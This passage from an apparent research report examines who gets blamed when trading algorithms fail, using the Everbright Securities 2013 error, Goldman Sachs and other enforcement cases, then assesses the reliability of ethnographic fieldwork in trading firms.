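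Elish objects that people focus on the nearest person and overlook designers and managers who may have had more control, though she doesn't claim that such operators did nothing wrong. She expects this mainly when an accident gets immediate publicity and the operator could see that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to correct it. The Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, is her counter-example. Its operators could not see the fault, and by the time the press reported it, months of inquiries had traced it to the manufacturer.

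She studied public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and chose a few accidents to illustrate moral crumple zones, so her work can't show how common they are. In trading, the clearest sign of one would be a regulator or employer penalizing the person running the program for a fault that investigators traced to the program's design or limits, or to the firm's managers.

### 26,082 orders in two seconds

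At Everbright Securities, a Chinese brokerage, Yang Jianbo ran an 18-person department that traded with the firm's own money. On 16 August 2013, one of his traders was using a program to profit from small differences between the price of a fund and the prices of the 180 Shanghai shares it tracked. The trader's limit for the day was 80 million yuan.

Zhang, in *内部控制与风险管理缺陷及其防控对策*, a Chinese teaching case on internal controls, reproduces the firm's account of what went wrong:

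1. At 11:02 a.m. the trader sent a batch of orders worth at most 2 million yuan.
2. Just after 11:05, the program that generated orders produced 26,082 unintended ones within two seconds.
3. A second program, which sent orders to the exchange, should have checked them against the money available. It did not do this properly for orders without a price limit, so it sent them all.
4. At 11:07 the trader noticed the abnormal total, and the exchange telephoned to ask about it. The trader cancelled the remaining orders and shut down the program that was generating them.

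The orders totaled 23.4 billion yuan ($3.8 billion), nearly 300 times the trader's limit, and Everbright bought 7.27 billion yuan of shares. The main Shanghai index rose 5.96% in about two minutes, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16*.

Two days later, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) reported that it had found clear defects in the firm's controls but, so far, no human operating error. People nevertheless called the accident a *wulong zhi*. Zhang explains that *wulong* is how Hong Kong reporters rendered the English "own goal", and *zhi* means finger. Traders use the phrase for typing mistakes, as English speakers use "fat finger". The name therefore implied that a person was to blame for something two programs had done, much as Elish would predict.

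### The afternoon trades

Everbright now owned shares it had bought during a surge it had caused, and it would lose about 73 million yuan for every 1% fall in their price. The department had a rule that traders should hedge after a system fault by taking an offsetting position. Before the lunch break, the trader began hedging by selling share-index futures, a trade that makes money if the market falls.

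Between about 11:40 and 12:40, Yang agreed with the firm's president and two other managers to hedge much more, and they put him in charge of it. Other investors did not know why the market had jumped. Some had heard that the government was planning reforms, others that the exchange's computers had failed. At 12:42 Everbright's board secretary denied the rumour that the firm had made a mistake.

When the market reopened at one o'clock, Yang's department sold another 6,877 futures contracts. Chinese rules did not let it sell the shares on the day it bought them, but it could exchange them for fund units, and it sold about 1.9 billion yuan of those. Everbright did not announce the error until about 2:20 p.m. By then the index was almost exactly back at the previous day's close.

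The CSRC ruled that the afternoon trades were insider trading, because Everbright knew the reason for the surge and the people it traded with did not. *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright* (Cai, 2013) reports that the regulator confiscated 87 million yuan of profit and fined the firm five times that amount. It banned Yang and the other three managers from the industry for life and fined them 600,000 yuan each. The board secretary had to pay 200,000 yuan for denying the error before establishing the facts.

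Yang sued the regulator, the CSRC, in February 2014. He argued that a trading error was not inside information and that his department had only followed its normal hedging strategy. He also said that Everbright had spoken to officials at the CSRC and the exchange before hedging, and that they had not objected. Asian Legal Business reports that the exchanges called some of his claims inaccurate without specifying which. In court, the CSRC replied that the error was inside information because it had greatly affected the market and had stayed secret for a long time (China Daily, 2014). Yang lost, and a higher court upheld the ruling, according to Shanghai Daily's *Court rejects appeal of former Everbright Securities executive against regulator*.

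The regulator had the better argument on the main point, because the buyers were at the same disadvantage whether Yang was hedging or speculating. If officials knew about the trades in advance, they share some of the blame, but the buyers still had no warning.

Yang is also a poor example of a moral crumple zone. He ran the department, helped to make the decision and received the same penalty as the firm's president. He was penalised for trades that four managers had discussed over lunch, not for the two seconds of faulty orders. He accepted part of the blame for the error, telling Ren of the South China Morning Post, "I have my responsibility over the erroneous trading".

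Everbright may have tried to blame someone outside the firm. It had designed the order generator itself but bought the second program from a Shanghai software company. According to press reports that Zhang cites, investigators found that Everbright's programmers had altered the system that night, possibly to shift responsibility to the supplier. The supplier said its job had been to carry out Everbright's strategy faithfully and that it had no part in anything else.

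Investors eventually won compensation. Bao (2023), in *证券内幕交易损害赔偿的公私法协作*, calls this the only successful civil claim for insider trading in China.

### Goldman Sachs, four days later

On 20 August 2013, a fault in Goldman Sachs's systems sent options orders with wrong prices to US exchanges. The Financial Times reported that the bank had put four senior technology specialists on leave. In 2015 the SEC fined the bank $7 million for inadequate controls.

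Goldman's choice of whom to put on leave suggests that it looked for the cause among its technologists before its traders. Leave is not a finding of guilt, though, and a firm may use it only to keep people away from a system while it investigates. When an algorithm fails, the person closest to the fault may be a programmer rather than the person who was watching the screen.

Another difference between the two cases was that US exchanges cancelled Goldman's trades at obviously wrong prices, under rules they had already written. Everbright asked the Shanghai exchange to cancel its trades too, but the exchange refused, saying that each order had complied with its rules, that the law protected completed trades and that cancelling them would hurt investors who had sold at high prices. If the exchange had cancelled the trades, Yang and his colleagues would have had no shares to hedge. A supervisor's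 legal danger after a fault can therefore depend on whether the exchange cancels the resulting trades.

### Fines for faults, charges for intentions

The table compares these penalties with those in three cases already described.

| Case | Who imposed the sanction | Target and sanction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | SEC | Firm: $12 million | Weak controls |
| Everbright, 2013 | CSRC | Firm: 523 million yuan, including confiscated profit | Insider trading after the fault |
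| Everbright, 2013 | CSRC | Four managers: life bans and 600,000 yuan each | Insider trading after the fault |
| Everbright, 2013 | CSRC | Board secretary: 200,000 yuan | False denial |
| Goldman Sachs, 2013 | SEC | Bank: $7 million | Weak controls |
| Goldman Sachs, 2013 | The bank | Four technologists: leave | Options error |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Two UK regulators | Bank: £61.6 million | Weak controls |
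| Two Sigma, 2021–23 | SEC | Firm: $90 million | Weaknesses it was slow to fix |
| Two Sigma, 2021–23 | SEC and prosecutors | Researcher: charges, not yet proved | Alleged fraud |

No regulator in these cases punished the person running the program for the fault itself. Firms paid for faults, and individuals faced penalties for what they allegedly did on purpose or, in the board secretary's case, for what he said in public. The trader Navinder Singh Sarao fits this pattern. Lange and colleagues ask whether he was a villain or someone whose small actions unintentionally set off the Flash Crash. He could be guilty of placing deceptive orders even if they had little to do with the crash.

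The Citigroup case almost reverses Elish's idea, because the regulators fined the bank and not the trader whose typing mistake began it.

However, these are all large, public cases, and firms rarely announce that they have cut a bonus or dismissed somebody over a smaller fault. A firm's own inquiry may also be more likely to blame the operator, because the log records to the second when a trader clicked "override" but not who should have set a limit and didn't. If trading has moral crumple zones, researchers are more likely to find them in personnel files than in enforcement records.

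### Who has to answer?

Regulators tend to fine firms partly because the rules place most duties on firms. The US rule that Knight broke requires a broker to control its own pre-trade checks, and its chief executive to certify each year that the checks comply. In the European Union, a firm remains fully responsible for its algorithmic trading even if it bought the software from a supplier. Under such a rule, Everbright would have gained little by blaming its supplier.

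Britain also requires each senior manager to have a written statement of his responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in his area, the regulator can penalise him only if it shows that he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Firms must also certify every year that certain staff are fit for their jobs, including those who approve trading algorithms or check that the algorithms comply with the rules.

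Naming the owner of an algorithm is harder. Since 2018, firms in the European Union have had to report which person or algorithm was responsible for the decision behind each trade, so a firm can enter an algorithm's identification code instead of a person's. The code can be traced to a person only if the firm keeps a good list of who is responsible for each program, and the UK regulator found in 2025 that some firms' lists had gaps.

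### "The algorithm did it"

These gaps support the opposite suspicion, that automation helps traders escape blame. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 listed "many hands" and blaming the computer among the barriers to holding anyone accountable for software. A pit trader who bought at a bad price had nobody else to blame, whereas a supervisor can blame the quant, the developer, the risk manager and the supplier. The supervisor may also attribute poor results to a software fault, despite sharing in the bonus when the program does well.

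The table is consistent with this view, since none of its penalties fell on a supervisor for failing to supervise. But that would also be true if the supervisors had done nothing wrong. The Citigroup case is the best evidence that traders can benefit, because the trader clearly contributed to the loss, though the bank may have disciplined the trader privately.

Spreading responsibility may also protect some people more than others. A manager who left a limit too loose two years before an accident can say that many others could have changed it, but the trader on duty has no such defence for the button he pressed.

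### Would fear of blame make a trader stop too soon?

The fieldwork contains very little about how fear of blame affects a trader's decision to step in. Lange and colleagues raise the question of responsibility but offer no interviews on it. Some currency traders worried about getting into trouble during the pound's fall in 2016, which suggests that fear can keep people out of a market. It doesn't show whether fear makes them quicker or slower to stop a faulty program.

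In principle, fear could lead a supervisor either to stop a program or to leave it running. Suppose a needless stop costs him $1,000 of his bonus and a missed fault costs him $20,000. If he sees a 10% chance of a fault, stopping the program costs him $900 on average and leaving it running costs him $2,000, so he stops it. If he can blame the algorithm for a missed fault and lose only $5,000, leaving it running costs him $500 on average, so he waits. In the earlier example, where he needed ten minutes to check for a fault, waiting cost the firm $20,000 on average and stopping cost it $6,000.

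Harsh blame causes the opposite mistake of stopping the program too readily. If a missed fault would end a trader's career and cost him $200,000, he would stop the program even at a 1% chance of a fault, when waiting would cost the firm only $2,000 on average.

A firm can reduce both problems by promising not to penalise anyone who stops a program for a reason on a written list. Tyler Capital's head of trading followed a written procedure when he took the firm out of the market, which probably made a costly precaution easier to defend. But a procedure protects a trader only if following it is lawful in the situation he faces. Everbright's rule required traders to hedge after a fault. The regulator did not treat the trades made under it that morning as insider trading, but four people lost their careers over more hedging of the same kind that afternoon, while the error was still secret.

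## How far can fieldwork in secretive firms be trusted?

Most of the evidence on supervisors' daily work comes from sociologists and anthropologists, who usually see only what a firm agrees to show them. They can't make a firm hand over its records, as a regulator investigating a trading accident can. The table compares their main studies of trading on screens and by algorithm.

| Study | When | Where | Interviews | Observation | Names and access |
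|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knorr Cetina and Bruegger | From 1996 | Currency desks, three Zurich banks | 90 | A year part-time by one researcher, then 36 full days by both | Banks unnamed; one researcher was a former trader |
| Beunza and colleagues | Oct–Dec 2011 | Funds, trading venues, brokers | 14, from over 60 people approached | None | Anonymous; individuals agreed to talk |
| Borch and colleagues | Observation in spring 2014 | High-frequency trading (HFT), one Wall Street firm | 22 high-frequency traders, over 40 others | Six weeks | Firm unnamed |
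| Seyfert | 2014–16 | 25 companies, mostly HFT firms | About 50 people | Visits | Traders unnamed |
| Lange | By 2016 | Five HFT firms | 82 | From a few hours to six weeks | Anonymous; she signed a confidentiality agreement |
| MacKenzie | By 2021 | HFT firms and others in the market | 337 for his 2021 book | Mainly interviews | Some interviewees named |
| Min and Borch, whole project | Sept 2017–Dec 2020 | 141 institutions | 189 | Mainly interviews | Mostly anonymous |
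| Min and Borch, Tyler Capital | From Nov 2017 | One London HFT firm | 23, with 18 people | Three visits of a couple of days each | Firm named; its managers gave access |

### Who says yes?

Beunza and colleagues interviewed 14 people, 21% of those they approached. Even if all 14 had said that traders constantly tune their algorithms, we still wouldn't know whether this was true for the other 79%. The researchers sought and got a range of views from different parts of the industry, but their interviews can't show how common each view is.

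Refusals bias a study most when they are related to what it examines. Suppose 20 of 100 trading firms have excellent controls, and half of those 20 would admit a researcher, but only four of the other 80 would. A researcher who visited all 14 willing firms would find excellent controls at ten of them, or 71%. Even if she described each firm accurately, she could badly overestimate how common excellent controls are in the industry.

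Tyler Capital is probably one of the proud firms. Its managers considered it exceptional and hoped to set a standard for risk management. Min and Borch suggest this may be why the managers allowed the firm to be named. They think it has gone further than most algorithmic trading firms in adopting the habits of high-reliability organisations. They add that other small firms have a similar incentive to be careful, because the owners' money is at stake. That is reasonable, although these owners also pay for the controls.

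A sample that makes trading firms look better than they are can still provide strong evidence of a weakness. If a firm this committed took almost 30 minutes to use its kill switch, it would be unwise to assume that less committed firms are quicker.

Researchers also meet few people from firms that failed. After its trading accident, Knight Capital soon had to sell itself to a competitor, and the detailed account of the accident comes from a regulator. Traders at surviving firms may credit their own discipline for survival that was partly luck, since a firm can neglect its kill switch for years without needing it.

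### What people leave out

Many interviewees in 2011 had reason to be careful because they felt under attack after the Flash Crash, according to Beunza and colleagues. They asked what the interview was for. Some distanced themselves from the label "high-frequency trading", even at firms the researchers had classed that way beforehand.

Duterme's *Be their guest, not their confidant* gives an example of what an interview can miss. After the financial crisis, Belgium restricted banks' trading on their own account. Most of the traders Duterme met said they now only carried out clients' orders. He then spent an afternoon beside an experienced currency trader, who placed many buy orders that no client had asked for. The trader explained that the price was low and that this was acceptable within certain limits. If inspectors asked, he could say he was anticipating a client's request.

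One afternoon can't show how common this is, but it is a useful warning because these traders had understated their discretion. Managers who want to sound in control may exaggerate how much their traders decide, while traders worried about inspectors may understate it.

People also leave things out because they no longer notice them. When Duterme asked traders where they got their information, they listed central bank announcements and company reports. None mentioned the Bloomberg Terminal, the data system that filled their screens. An algorithm supervisor might likewise forget to mention an alarm he dismisses fifty times a day.

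### How do you watch a program?

Observation worked for Duterme because the trader placed his orders by hand. If a program had placed them, Duterme would have seen only a changing position on a screen, and the trader might not have known why it was changing either.

Lange and colleagues call algorithms "objects of ignorance" and argue that they threaten the categories of traditional ethnography as well as its methods. A researcher has trouble seeing what a program does, and must also decide whether to treat it as the trader's tool or as a participant in the market.

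They respond by classifying ways to interpret an algorithm along a continuum of changing relations between traders and programs. They borrow the terms "quasi-object" and "quasi-subject" from the philosopher Michel Serres. One of Serres's examples was the ball in a game. The players move it, but where it goes also determines what each of them does next.

A trader uses the invented market-making program as a tool when he sets its half-spread, but he responds to it when an unexplained run of sales makes him check the price feed. A researcher who took up this idea would record how the relationship between trader and program changes during the day instead of deciding at the outset which is in charge.

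This would help to show when a supervisor leads and when he follows, but not how the program works. Lange met the same limit. She set out to study interacting algorithms "without reference to a conscious human subject", but her evidence still came from observing and interviewing people.

In her study of five HFT firms, Lange treats secrecy as part of her subject. She accepts that the firms controlled which meetings, training sessions and job interviews she attended, and that her account partly reflects what they wanted her to hear and see. She follows a study of scientists that analysed their descriptions of their discoveries without assuming the descriptions were accurate. Her work is therefore better evidence of how traders present their ignorance than of how much they know.

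Lange merged several firms into one account, so readers also can't tell which features occurred in the same firm. If one firm put filters on its screens and another was slow to trace faults, the filters could seem to have caused the delay.

### Rare days and dull ones

A visiting researcher will probably miss a serious accident. If a firm has one every 250 trading days on average, a researcher who stays for six weeks, or 30 trading days, has about an 11% chance of seeing one. With three two-day visits, the chance is about 2%. She would need to stay for 173 trading days, more than eight months, to have an even chance. Fieldworkers therefore have to reconstruct most accidents from memories and documents, as Min and Borch did with the cut cables.

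Ordinary days are easier to see, but they can be hard to record. Souleles tried to type everything everyone said in the options trading room he studied. He also noted who came and went, what they ate and what was on television. He took about 1,000 pages of notes, most of them dialogue.

Such notes are excellent for studying how traders argue about a price. They are less suited to studying boredom, because a supervisor who stares at a graph for an hour without speaking gives the observer little to type. The observer also makes the shift less boring by giving the trader someone to talk to.

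Souleles could not take part in the work because the team he studied would never have let him trade with its money. Zaloom, however, trained as a screen trader, so she had some experience of the job she described.

### The same people twice

Some of the best-known studies share their evidence. Hansen and Borch's article on uncertainty draws on 182 interviews, Min and Borch's on 189, and Borch's 2022 article on machine learning on 213. The first two cover almost the same three years, and Min and Borch name Hansen as having helped conduct their interviews. If the smaller sets lie within the largest, as seems likely, the three articles draw on 213 interviews in total, not 584.

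Lange's later article probably draws on the same six weeks that Borch and colleagues spent at a Wall Street firm, since she worked on both studies. MacKenzie's totals have similarly grown from one publication to the next.

Researchers have good reason to reuse interviews that were hard to get. But if two articles agree because they quote the same traders, the second does little to confirm the first. If one of those traders exaggerated how calmly he watches his program, both articles will mislead their readers.

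*Distributed seeing*, a study of automated trading by another team, is more valuable for this purpose. It concludes that traders and algorithms each see the market incompletely, and that automation leaves people with "mending work". This agrees with what Seyfert's traders said about intervening when a program was out of step with the market. Neither study shows how often supervisors have to intervene.

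### The case for trusting Tyler Capital

Min and Borch concede that their analysis might look "rose-tinted", because people at any trading firm have an interest in seeming reliable. They tried to guard against this by comparing the accounts of staff from every team and rank with each other and with 324 pages of confidential documents on the firm's finances, strategy and incidents. The managers met every request for more material. The researchers also returned to the firm over a year and a half, which let them follow up on earlier answers, and compared it with the other firms in their project.

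These are good protections against a boastful manager. If the head of trading had claimed that he stopped the program within five minutes of the cable break, an engineer or the incident report could have contradicted him. These protections are weaker against a mistake that everybody in the firm shares, and a researcher can request only the documents she knows about. The cables broke nine months before the interviews began, so staff are unlikely to have written the incident report to impress sociologists, though they may have written it with a regulator in mind.

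The firm's candour is another reason to trust the account. Managers and staff described incidents in detail, even though these suggested that the firm's precautions might not prevent every disaster. The researchers admit that naming the firm could have made them less comfortable criticising it, but say that nobody pressed them to be kind. Naming it also lets other people check the account, for instance by asking the network provider about its cables.

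More access would not necessarily remove bias. Duterme, who wants researchers to observe more, acknowledges complaints that some ethnographers get too close to the people they study and repeat their point of view. Suspicion can also mislead researchers. Min and Borch note that Coombs, who found that Germany's tagging rule had strengthened compliance officers, warned fellow sociologists against automatically dismissing financial regulation as ineffective.

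### Records from outside the fieldwork

Investigators can get details that no firm would volunteer to a visitor, such as the 97 unread e-mails at Knight Capital or the 711 warnings at Citigroup. But they examine firms where something has gone wrong, and they look for broken rules, so their reports show which limits were missing but reveal little about what a supervisor was thinking. Some reports, including the one on Knight, are settlements, so nobody tested their findings in court.

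Court records can give another side of a story, as Jian Wu's filing and Yang Jianbo's lawsuit did. Both men had a lot to gain from being believed, so their claims need checking as much as what traders say in interviews. Court records are also unlikely to mention a supervisor who dozes through a fault but breaks no law.

Market data have the advantage of including firms that refuse to talk. More than 15,000 traders dealt in the main share-index future on the day of the Flash Crash, about a thousand times the number of people the Foresight team interviewed. Researchers could use the trading records to check the claim that everyone had left the market.

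The same records can't show whether a person or a line of code stopped a program, or why. In October 2014, prices of US Treasury notes soared for six minutes and fell back over the next six. Min and Borch write that there was no apparent reason for this, even though US authorities had published a report on the episode. They also point out that the official documents on the Flash Crash mostly describe the market as a whole, so those documents contain little about decisions inside firms.

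A log of supervisors' own actions would be more useful than any of these for measuring how often they intervene. It could list the time of each change, the type of setting changed, who approved it and what the program did next. The firm could remove the values, so that readers would see that someone had changed a weight but not what the weight was. Interviewers could then ask a trader about particular entries. He would find it harder to describe an ideal in place of what he did than if they asked him in general when he steps in.

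### How old is the evidence?

The latest dated fieldwork in the table ended in December 2020. Borch's 2026 book draws on more than a decade of research, so much of its material must be years old. Most of what researchers have observed therefore predates the trading systems of 2025 and 2026. The UK regulator's 2025 review is newer, but it relied on documents and meetings rather than watching people trade.

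Some findings will become outdated sooner than others. Lange's description of HFT algorithms as "rather dumb and simple" may stop being true as hardware gets faster. The older research includes people who supervised learned systems, such as Tyler Capital's staff, but it can't show how anyone would supervise a program that writes its own code. Findings about tired people on night shifts should hold for longer, as long as firms still have people working those shifts.
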